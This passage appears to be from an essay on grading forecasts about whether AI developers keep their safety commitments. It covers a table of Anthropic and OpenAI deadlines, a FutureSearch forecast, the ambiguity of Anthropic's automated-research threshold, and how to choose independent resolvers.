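| 1 July 2027 | Anthropic will complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements | Anthropic judges its own progress and keeps some details secret |
| July 2027 | OpenAI will have dedicated 20% of its 2023 computing power to controlling very capable AI | Nobody outside knows how to calculate the share |

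The February date for the Risk Report assumes that Anthropic uses its full six months after the August 2026 report. The date for the outside review is one year after version 3.0.

Six of the seven promises are Anthropic's, so this list alone would mostly test one company. Graders could add routine promises that come due with every release, such as publishing test results on time. Six developers with six releases each per year would supply 36 cases annually, though releases from the same company aren't fully independent.

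Predicting whether a developer will keep a conditional promise takes more than one probability. An AI-generated forecast from FutureSearch gives a 78% chance that, before 21 May 2027, Anthropic will formally announce that a model has crossed one of its next thresholds, or activate the matching safeguards. That forecast covers only whether the promise's condition will be met. A grader would also have to estimate whether the promise will still be in force then, and whether Anthropic will keep it.

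Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research will probably be the hardest to grade. According to FutureSearch, Anthropic said in a filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expects, while its system cards still place its current models below the threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* describes a more cautious filing, in which Anthropic said it might soon reach the threshold and was considering changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay apply only to models that reach this level of capability. It could therefore acknowledge dramatic acceleration across the company, maintain that no particular model has triggered either promise, and revise both promises before any model does.

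A grader who registers a forecast about those promises should save the current text and decide now whether a company-wide declaration counts as the trigger. Someone independent should settle disputes, though that person may not stay independent. Habryka named five people who could resolve his market if he and Hubinger disagreed. The third, Holden Karnofsky, later joined Anthropic and led the rewrite.
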